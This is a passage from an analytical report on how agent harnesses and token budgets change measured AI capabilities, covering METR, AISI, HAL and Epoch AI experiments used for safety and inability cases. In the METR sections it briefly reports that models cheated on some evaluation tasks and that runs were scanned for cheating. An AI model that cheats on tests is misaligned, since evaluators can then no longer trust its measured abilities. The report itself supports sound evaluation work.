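Much of the 1,600-fold difference in dollars may come from the amount of work rather than from a higher budget for each task, because a day of use covers many tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, and that two thirds of them had four or more agents running at once at peak times. If a workday is eight hours, that is about 46 hours of agent work a day, enough for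 roughly 170 to 440 of imec's runs, which averaged 6 to 16 minutes.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily Codex users at the company regularly generated over 60 hours of agent work in a day by running agents in parallel.

Daily spending doesn't even give an upper limit on spending per task. One researcher might spend $2,400 in a day on 40 small jobs, at $60 each. Another might spend the same amount every day for two working weeks on one hard problem, or $24,000 in total. Both would appear as $2,400 a day. Comparing product use with an evaluation budget would require OpenAI to publish spending per task, how long each task would take a skilled person, and how often someone stepped in.

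OpenAI's researchers are also unusual customers, because they work for the company that makes the agent and it has good reason to let them use a lot of it. Still, their spending shows that some people will pay for, or at least accept, budgets far above those of most tests. An evaluator can't dismiss a $100 run as unrealistic when median spending across a whole research organisation is $2,400 a day. A criminal with a stolen credit card might be able to spend less than that, and a state might be able to spend much more.

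It is harder to tell what the extra spending achieved. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46%, while the researchers' use of agents also rose steeply. But OpenAI released new models during those months, and it warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate. Isolating the effect of the budget requires running the same model on the same tasks with different budgets.

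## Direct comparisons of product agents with research harnesses

The simplest way to test whether a model performs better in a product agent than in a research harness is to run it in both on the same tasks. METR did this with two models in February 2026 and found no clear difference. Two months earlier, another team had moved Claude Opus 4.5 from the team's own harness to Claude Code on a benchmark of scientific papers, and the model's accuracy had nearly doubled. The two teams compared the products with very different research harnesses, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

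### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Some readers suspected that METR's results were too low because most of them came from ReAct and Triframe. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard to make their products good at software engineering, so a model might do much better in them. METR had already tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and seen no major improvement. The February test repeated the check with newer versions of the products and a newer set of tasks.

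METR compared the agents by their 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which METR estimates mostly by paying people to do the task. The agent then attempts all the tasks, and METR finds its time horizon by fitting a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. According to METR (2026), the new set has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

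ReAct goes straight to each action, whereas Triframe first has the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them. Suppose a Triframe agent is finding out why a program prints a wrong total. The advice might be to reproduce the error before reading any code. One proposal might be to run the program on a small input, and another to open the file that does the sum. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated proposal. The extra model calls help only if the model can recognise a good action among its own suggestions. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

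Codex has a better tool for editing files than ReAct does. Both products give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's harnesses do, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each developer has also optimised its product for its own models.

METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those it already had for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary measurements suggested that each model did better in that harness than in the other, so METR was comparing each product with the stronger of its two harnesses. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per run in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 had 16 million in both Codex and Triframe.

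After the runs, METR looked for technical faults in the transcripts of tasks on which a product had done much worse than the research harness. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. If anything, this check favoured the products, because METR looked for faults where the products had done badly. METR also had a language model scan all the runs for cheating and checked the flagged ones by hand.

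### What the bootstrap figures mean

Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and runs in the test. METR draws many samples at random from the original results, so that some results appear several times in a sample and others not at all, and recalculates the time horizons for each sample. It draws at three levels: groups of related tasks, single tasks and runs. If one agent has the longer time horizon in nearly every sample, its lead does not depend on a few tasks that happened to favor it.

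The 50.7% for Claude Code means that its measured time horizon was almost the same as ReAct's. The 14.5% for Codex means that Triframe led in about 85.5% of samples, short of the 97.5% usually required for statistical significance. If Codex and Triframe were equally good, chance would still give one of them a lead at least this large in about 29% of tests.

The test does not prove that the programs are equally good either, because the measurements are imprecise. In January, METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (95% confidence interval 170 to 729) and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes (117 to 480). In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, so these figures give only a rough idea of the uncertainty. If the errors for the product and the research harness were independent, the difference would be significant only if one time horizon were at least about 2.7 times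 the other.

The real threshold is lower because both programs ran the same tasks, and much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both results in the same direction. If the two results shared 80% of their variance, the threshold would be a factor of about 1.6. METR gives no confidence interval for the ratio. Its test makes a very large advantage for the products unlikely, but Claude Code could be a quarter better than ReAct without the test detecting it.

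Comparing scores task by task can reveal smaller differences. When METR moved from Vivaria, its older evaluation software, to Inspect, it ran five models in both. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. But when METR paired the scores by task, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria. METR took this as evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, although o3's time horizon on the new tasks was nearly the same in both systems. The February comparison reports no paired test for Claude Code or Codex.

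### The check on the token budget

An equal token budget could still have put the products at a disadvantage if they needed more tokens for the same work. To check, METR plotted a version of the cumulative success curve for each agent, which showed its score at each token count with unfinished runs counted as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still rising at 8 million tokens, so METR ran that agent again with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon "barely changed", and METR concluded that the token budget probably wasn't a major factor.

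The way METR draws the curve could explain why it was still rising at the cap even though four times the budget made almost no difference. A run earns credit only when it ends, so an agent that already has a working answer gets no credit while it keeps checking. If a message then warns that tokens are running low, the agent may submit. Many runs would then succeed just before the cap, wherever it was set. In its report on another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR attributes a late rise in some models' curves to such a reminder. McFadyen and colleagues use a version of the curve that avoids this problem by giving credit from the moment a run first reaches its best score.

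The rerun is good evidence that a shortage of tokens did not cause Claude Code's failure to beat ReAct. But METR gives no figure for the new time horizon, and it did not give ReAct, Triframe or Codex a larger budget. It was less worried about those three because their curves had levelled off more clearly, but a curve can level off because of a limit in the harness, as the invented example in an earlier section showed.

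Triframe and Codex can also take very different numbers of actions on the same token budget. For example, if an agent's prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each action, and the budget counts all input, 16 million tokens allow 169 actions at one call per action. If Triframe makes six calls per action (one for advice, three for proposals and two for ratings), each with the full history, the same budget allows only 64 actions. In exchange, those actions may be better chosen.

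The provider's interface affects this number too. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an OpenAI interface that could not return several replies to one request. Its harness therefore used more tokens per action, and METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per run, the highest it had used until then. In the example, an interface that could return all three proposals to one request, and both ratings to another, would send the history three times per action instead of six. Triframe could then take 94 actions with 16 million tokens instead of 32 million.

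### Limits of the February test

METR ran Claude Code and Codex using existing adaptations for Inspect, with the token messages and retries mentioned earlier, so its setup differed from what customers use. For one group of related tasks, it left out the messages because of a scoring problem. The retries can only have helped the products. The effect of the messages is harder to judge, because they let an agent plan its token use but may also prompt it to submit too early.

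There was also no user, and a user could have corrected some of the mistakes METR describes with one sentence. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. METR wonders whether the model tends to avoid unchecking an item it has already checked off. If so, the to-do list that Claude Code adds to a simple loop may sometimes hurt performance.

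In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results, so it got no information from them. A larger token budget would not have restored those queries.

Running Codex with GPT-5 may have put it at a disadvantage, because OpenAI also offered GPT-5-Codex, which might use Codex much better. METR chose GPT-5 to compare Codex directly with Triframe, and it doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than twice GPT-5's time horizon. But a nearly twofold increase could still matter in a safety case with a narrow margin.

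Both models are also old by now. From this test and its earlier ones, METR concluded that the difference "probably isn't huge" for other recent models, and it expected to repeat the comparison as new models came out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how much the public models have changed since. Stronger models make the comparison harder, because if a model solves nearly all the tasks in both programs, the test can't show which program is better. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228 tasks.

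### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex

In one of METR's comparisons, the product agent Codex did much worse than METR's research harness. In November 2025, METR reported a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in METR's harness and estimated less than an hour for the same model in Codex. A simple harness that compacted its context automatically also appeared to do worse than METR's. METR suspects that Codex suits somewhat different work from the tasks in METR's test.

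The gap is nearly threefold, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the February test. METR could not run Codex on exactly the same tasks, for infrastructure reasons, and calls the findings preliminary. It was also short of time. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results so far and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft of the report two days later.

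METR had some protection against missing a better set-up because OpenAI said it had shared with METR any internal tools or elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on this statement but did not verify it. A shortage of tokens seems unlikely to have limited the result in METR's own harness, since the model gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per run. METR does not give a separate budget for the Codex runs.

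If the estimate is roughly right, an evaluator who tested this model only in Codex, because Codex is the product, would have understated the model's unattended capabilities by a factor of almost three.

### Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can use the code and data from papers in computer science, social science and medicine to reproduce their results. The agent has to set up the code, run it and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models under common conditions, ran the benchmark in its own harness, CORE-Agent. The team had built CORE-Agent with a general-purpose library to make models easy to swap.

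In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, posted in December 2025, the HAL team reported a result from Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. Carlini had run Opus 4.5 in a harness that used Claude Code, and found that it did far better than in CORE-Agent. The team spent three days checking the result. These are the scores before any regrading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change with Claude Code |
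|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 36 points higher |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 18 points higher |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 14 points higher |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 41% | Almost 10 points lower |

Carlini had also found faults in the grading. After checking the answers by hand, the HAL team marked Opus 4.5's responses correct on eight tasks. It removed a ninth task because the paper's data were no longer online. The model's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%, leaving two tasks unsolved.

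Some of the errors came from how the team allowed for small variations in results. It had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval calculated from those runs. When all three results were identical, the interval had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. In other tasks, the question was ambiguous and the grader accepted only one reading. Few of these faults were visible when the team built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20%.

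The 95% is not directly comparable with CORE-Agent's 42%, since the team published no regraded score for CORE-Agent. A 95% score with two failures, however, implies that the test had roughly 40 tasks. Even if the grader had wrongly failed CORE-Agent on all eight faulty tasks, regrading would have raised its score to only a little over 60%.

With about 40 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two scores is 10 or 11 percentage points, if we treat the tasks as independent. The 36-point gain for Opus 4.5 is more than three times that, so chance is a poor explanation. The other three differences are less than twice the standard error. Claude Code may well have helped both Sonnet models and hurt Opus 4.1, but we can't be sure from these scores alone.

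The HAL team was unsure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent might have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. Either explanation would fit the large gain for Opus 4.5 and the apparent loss for Opus 4.1.

A difference in budget could also have contributed. The team doesn't state a token, time or cost limit for either program, so a reader can't tell whether the limits matched. If CORE-Agent had the tighter limit, it would have lowered scores most for the model that could best use more steps, which may have been Opus 4.5. Opus 4.1's lower score in Claude Code suggests that a bigger budget was not the whole explanation, though with so few tasks this is weak evidence.

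### How both results can be right

METR's test may have been too imprecise to detect a modest advantage for Claude Code, but it could hardly have missed one as large as on CORE-Bench. A rough conversion shows why. In METR's fitted curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person t minutes are

odds = (h / t)^β,

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gives a time horizon of 162 minutes at 50% success and about 30 minutes at 80%. Odds at 80% are 4 to 1, so 4 = (162/30)^β, and β is about 0.82.

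Going from 42% to 78% raises the odds from 0.72 to 3.55, a factor of 4.9. With the same β, the time horizon would have to grow by a factor of 4.9^(1/0.82), or about 7, to match that. The tasks and the model are different, so the equivalent increase in time horizon could be much smaller or larger. But even with independent errors, METR's test would have detected a factor of 3. It could have missed a factor of 1.5, which would raise the model's chance of success on a task only from 50% to 58%.

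The most likely explanation is that ReAct suits Opus 4.5 much better than CORE-Agent did, so Claude Code could be about as good as ReAct and far better than CORE-Agent. METR uses a development set to choose a harness for each model, and fixes spurious failures before the main test. HAL kept the same harness for every model to compare the models with each other. That policy is reasonable for a leaderboard but poor for showing that a model can't do a task, because such a claim has to rest on the best result the model can get.

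The HAL team reached a similar conclusion. It had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness would work for all models, but it now thinks this may no longer be true. It was considering harnesses suited to particular models, and it asked AI companies to name the harness whenever they publish a score.

The tasks could also account for some of the difference. CORE-Bench agents spend much of their effort getting other people's software to install and run, and one of the two remaining failures came from a package conflict. Claude Code may be especially good at this kind of work. METR's tasks cover a broader range, from short programming exercises to AI research, so an advantage on one kind of task could disappear in the average. Running ReAct on CORE-Bench would help settle the question, but neither team reports having done so.

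### What a direct comparison cannot separate

When an evaluator moves a model from a research harness to a product, the tools, instructions and error handling all change at once. These changes can each have a large effect but offset one another, so the total effect is small. In METR's test, Claude Code's subagents might have helped Opus 4.5 on some tasks while its to-do list hurt the model's performance on others. The 50.7% figure is consistent with that, but also with none of these features making any difference.

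Training also complicates the comparison, because the best program depends on the model. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, although both harnesses come from METR. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code apparently raised the scores of three models and lowered that of a fourth. The 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained with Claude Code therefore apply only to one model in two particular programs. They don't measure how good Claude Code is, and an evaluator can't add them to another model's score as a correction.

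Grading can change a result by as much as the harness does. METR calculated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from the same runs under several scoring rules. Leaving out seven tasks that it had identified as faulty raised the time horizon from the official 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also marked 14 of 385 runs as failures because the model cheated, and counting only those differently, as successes, gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Both changes together gave around 5 hours 15 minutes, almost twice the official figure.

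Grading faults can affect one program more than another, even when both attempt the same tasks. If one program ends its answers with a line break and the other doesn't, a strict grader will fail only the first. METR found a fault of this kind in its February test because it read the transcripts where the products had done badly. If it had relied on the automatic scores, it would have attributed some of the lost points to Claude Code and Codex.

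The budget is the easiest of these factors to hold constant, and METR did so for tokens. But agents may rank differently at different budgets, so a comparison at one budget isn't enough. METR tested Claude Code at a second budget, but not the other three agents. CORE-Bench has no comparison at a matched budget.

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a model can do a task doesn't always need to separate these causes. Opus 4.5 solved nearly all of CORE-Bench in Claude Code, so it can do such work, whether it succeeded because of training, tools or a larger budget. The cause matters when the model fails in both programs, because the evaluator then has to decide what to improve before concluding that the model can't do the task.

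When METR took the best result on each task from all the agents it had tested, it got a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warns that this method favours whichever agent was luckiest on each task and may include runs that cheated. It doubts that any agent with one attempt per task could get near 10 hours. However, an attacker who can recognise a success can make several attempts and use several agents.

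## Experiments that vary the token limit

UK AISI has run experiments like METR's rerun of Claude Code with four times as many tokens, but on a much larger scale. Both change only the token limit and keep the model, harness and tasks the same. AISI found that a larger budget helps a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

### How AISI varied the budget

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (real software engineering problems), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), and HealthBench (medical advice). Every model ran in the same ReAct-style harness, which compacted the context at 130,000 tokens.

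Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback after every submission on whether the answer was correct and five without. The almost 24,000 runs had caps of 5 to 30 million tokens, covering all input, output and reasoning. The team also reused AISI's earlier results on two sets of security tests: a suite of 71 short challenges, capped at 50 million tokens, and The Last Ones, a single long exercise on a simulated company network, capped at 100 million.

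Agents could submit any number of answers, and a run on a pass-or-fail task succeeded if any answer was correct. A larger budget therefore allowed more guesses as well as longer work. This probably matters most on Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools and mostly made many short attempts.

### Converting hours and turns into tokens

To find out how much ordinary tests miss, the team needed to know the budgets those tests use, which many publications omit. Of the 61 sources the team checked, 42 gave no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn limit. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, ranging from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro that include a turn limit stop the agent after 50 to 250 turns.

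McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens using their own runs. For each run, they looked up how many tokens the agent had used by the time the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these counts for each model and took the median of those averages. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens, partly because each call resends the history.

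The converted figures depend on AISI's harness and on the speed of the providers' servers. An agent with a longer starting prompt would have used more tokens by its 50th turn, and an agent using a faster server would have made more calls in ten minutes. An evaluator therefore can't assume that 3.3 hours in Claude Code also corresponds to the 7.3 million tokens AISI calculated for Terminal-Bench.

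### Gains beyond typical budgets

The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical published budget and AISI's cap. Where published budgets cover a range, the starting point is the upper end. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | AISI's cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
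|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.93 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.47 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath scores rose by fairly similar amounts per tenfold increase in the token limit. The total gain was only 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with 11.7 on FrontierMath, but AISI's cap on Terminal-Bench was just 1.4 times the upper end of the typical range, while its cap on FrontierMath was ten times the typical budget. The Terminal-Bench rate is rough because it comes from a small gain over a short range, but it suggests that agents had more to gain above 10 million tokens.

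On SWE-Bench Pro, the extra budget added little, partly because few runs used all of it. Without feedback, 7.9% of runs reached the cap of 30 million tokens, and the harness ended the others because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. With feedback, 0.3% reached the cap. Raising the cap further would do little unless something also made the agent try a different approach.

The FrontierMath result is large but uncertain. AISI used only 12 problems, so 11.7 points equals about 1.4 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. The problems are public, so the newer models may also have been trained on some of them.

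All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the typical 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The agents had no tools on HealthBench, so they had little to check their answers against. However, they also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose by 8.3 points even without feedback.

### Two figures for software tasks

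AISI also reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This is consistent with the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points because the figures cover different parts of the curves. On SWE-Bench Pro, the entire 1-to-10-million range lies within the typical budgets. On Terminal-Bench, the typical range ends at 7.3 million tokens, so most of the increase comes before the point where the 1.3-point gain starts.

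It isn't clear whether the 25% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points. About two thirds of runs on each benchmark succeeded at the full cap, so the score at 1 million tokens was about 53% if the increase was relative, or a little over 40% if it was in percentage points. Either way, the first few million tokens mattered far more than the last few.

The choice of "typical" budget therefore matters. An evaluator who copies the shortest time limit on Terminal-Bench stops the agent at about 1 million tokens and misses most of the improvement AISI found, while one who copies the longest misses only 1.3 points of it. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks are closer to the low end. This also explains how AISI can describe its 10-million-token cap as ten times what public evaluations typically report.

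### The slope at the cap

To judge whether a curve is still rising at the cap, McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain over the last doubling of the budget. If y(t) is the score in percentage points at t tokens, the slope at the cap is

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. The team calls a curve flat if g is below 1 point per tenfold increase, which means the second half of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

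Suppose an agent's score rises from 62% at 5 million tokens to 63.5% at 10 million. The slope is 1.5 / 0.3, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the curve is still rising. If the score rises only to 62.2%, the slope is about 0.7 and the curve counts as flat.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with results on the short security challenges were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off after completing most of the exercise.

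A few runs can decide whether a model is above the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, each model had 430 runs with feedback and 430 without, and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to make either curve count as rising. On FrontierMath, each model had only 60 runs of each kind, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. The result for one model on FrontierMath therefore means little, but all ten models on the security challenges are unlikely to be above the threshold by luck.

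The slope also depends on the model's age. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while the newer ones generally kept improving. Newer models often need fewer tokens for a task that older ones could solve, but they can also solve harder tasks, which take more. An evaluator who found last year that 10 million tokens was enough would have to check again with this year's model.

### Security tasks with up to 50 million tokens

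AISI saw the same pattern in security tests that it ran with the company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If that continues, going from 50 to 100 million tokens helps as much as going from 5 to 10 million did but takes ten times as many extra tokens, so there is no obvious point at which an evaluator should set the limit.

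With the cap at 50 million tokens, a run cost $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed often, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that are stuck. AISI suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success.

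Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost, but it can stop an inability test too early. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, spends $2 on each, and solves four. The cost per success is $5. The evaluator then lets the agent spend up to $8 more on each of the six unsolved tasks, and it solves one of them just before the limit. The total is now $68 for five successes, or $13.60 each. The smaller budget had the lower cost per success, but a developer who stopped there might have wrongly said that the model couldn't do the task it solved with the larger one.

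### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI also estimates 80% time horizons for security tasks, measuring task length in expert time. It found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most capable models from about 2 hours to 14. For one recent model, the estimate rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

A difference of this size is comparable to a year of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons measured with the 2.5-million-token cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, time horizons would take about 13 months to grow from 2 to 14 hours.

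The token budget also affects the estimated speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the larger budget. If time horizons doubled every 5 months at the lower cap, they would double about every 3 months at the higher one. A forecast based on the lower cap would then predict too late a date for a dangerous level of ability.

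AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI deliberately kept the low cap of 2.5 million tokens so that models could be compared over time. Without it, the newest models solved so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. METR (2026) likewise notes that a spending limit can reveal differences between models that would all score near the top with a larger budget. A cap that works for tracking progress can therefore be too low to support a claim that a model cannot do a task.

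The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the data, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. For almost two thirds of the tasks, the human times are expert estimates rather than measurements. The increase from 2 to 14 hours is good evidence that the cap matters, but the size of the increase could change if the suite included more long tasks.

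### Why long tasks run out first

Longer tasks need more tokens because they involve more work. AISI compared the time a person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks. Even these minimum token counts were higher for longer tasks, so wasteful runs alone don't explain the pattern.

*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can do without written reasoning, similarly finds that ten times the human time corresponds to roughly 15 times the reasoning tokens. If this also holds for an agent's total tokens, and a one-hour task needs 2 million, a ten-hour task would need 30 million. A cap of 2.5 million would leave the agent some room on the shorter task, but stop it after a twelfth of the tokens it needs for the longer one.

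The harness can increase the difference, because total input can grow with the square of the number of steps until compaction starts, and roughly in proportion to the number of steps after that.

The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could do it. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks in AISI's short-challenge suite. When AISI removed the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

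But an agent doesn't always need a large budget for tasks that take humans a long time. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks every time with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI notes that the relationship varies a lot and may shift as models become more efficient. Human time is a useful guide to where a cap is likely to matter, but an evaluator still has to check whether the unsolved runs reached the cap.

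### MirrorCode and budgets of a billion tokens

The largest budgets in these experiments come from MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original program, read its documentation and test its own version. Epoch AI uses a simple ReAct harness with compaction, and hides about a third of the tests so that the agent can't pass by storing the right answers.

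According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 spent $251 and 14 hours rebuilding gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI thinks the work would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly still a failure. A $10 limit would have stopped the $251 run after 4% of the spending.

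In the original experiments, attempts had no time limit and, except on the largest programs, a limit of 1 billion tokens. One attempt on a large program ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt on its leaderboard but stops each attempt after 7 days, so the 19-day attempt would not have finished under the new rules.

A large budget didn't make every task solvable. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, but that no model solved the most complex programs. According to the developers, quoted in Import AI (2026), leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs. The stronger models can use budgets that would have been wasted on their predecessors.

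MirrorCode may overstate what agents could do with unfamiliar programs, because the originals are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. But memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, since Opus 4.7 and other models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they seemed to have memorised. The benchmark also gives agents unusually good feedback by letting them compare their work with a correct program thousands of times. An agent with that feedback can make more use of a billion tokens than one that has to guess whether it is finished.

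### Budget that agents leave unused

Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex, Kimi Code and Gemini CLI in 100-million-token sessions on 14 open-ended tasks. The agents tended to stop on their own long before the budget ran out. With the restarts described earlier, all four kept finding better solutions, although the gains eventually slowed.

Agents can use a smaller share of their budget as it grows. In one set of optimisation tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of scored examples. With a larger budget, it used more examples but a smaller fraction of its budget. When the harness did not let it finish until it had used 95% of the budget, it used many examples to rescore old attempts. This budget was in examples rather than tokens, but an agent forced to use up its tokens could waste them in a similar way.

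Agents are also poor at judging whether using more tokens is worthwhile. In Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, GPT-5.4 worked on software tasks in mini-SWE-agent with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. Ramp, which has a commercial interest in controlling spending, showed the agent how many tokens it had left. The agents Ramp tested, from several model families, never mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages, and their token use and success rates hardly changed. When Ramp added a tool for requesting more tokens, the agent never used it.

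Ramp then made the agent choose between stopping and continuing when it reached the limit. The agent continued 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. A prompt change unrelated to the state of the work therefore changed many of the decisions.

Other models were not much better at deciding whether the agent should get more tokens. Ramp gave six models a summary of the agent's work on 100 tasks, half of which the agent would go on to solve with more tokens. Four of the models were right 49% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 65% and Opus 4.7 reached 67%. When Ramp told them the actual chance of success on each task, all six made the right choice every time, so their mistakes came from misjudging that chance from the summary.

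An evaluator testing an inability claim therefore shouldn't rely on the agent, or another model, to judge when more tokens won't help. The best of these judges was 67% accurate and would have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

Ramp's results also give some support to drawing the whole success curve from one set of long runs, because agents that ignore the counter should work the same way whatever the cap. But Ramp's budgets were tiny compared with AISI's, and METR's agents may have responded to their token messages, so an evaluator would still want to check the curve with a few runs at a lower cap.

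### What one harness can tell us about another

AISI's curves describe particular models in AISI's harness. McFadyen and colleagues list using a single harness as a limitation, and AISI said of its earlier security tests that it couldn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's. If a model's performance levels off at 10 million tokens in ReAct, we can't conclude that 10 million is enough for the same model in Claude Code. Claude Code sends a different prompt and may start subagents, so it does a different amount of work with the same number of tokens.

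The height of the curve doesn't carry over to other programs either. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling the budget added only 0.3 points, and about a third of the runs still failed, so a higher cap in AISI's harness would probably not have helped much. A product with better tools might solve some of the failed tasks using fewer tokens than ReAct had already spent. It might also do worse, as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max apparently did in Codex.

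METR's check on Claude Code doesn't show how many tokens Opus 4.5 would need there for security tasks either. A success in any program still disproves a claim that the model can't do the task. For tasks the model failed in the harness, the evaluator also has to run the same model in the product.

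## Experiments that run one model in several harnesses under time and step limits

AISI varied the budget inside a single harness. Other researchers have kept the model and the tasks the same and changed the harness, usually limiting time or turns rather than tokens. In most of their tests, the harness changed the pass rate by a few percentage points, but in some it changed the rate by 20 points or more. Tight limits explain some of the large gaps, but not all.

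### What a time limit counts

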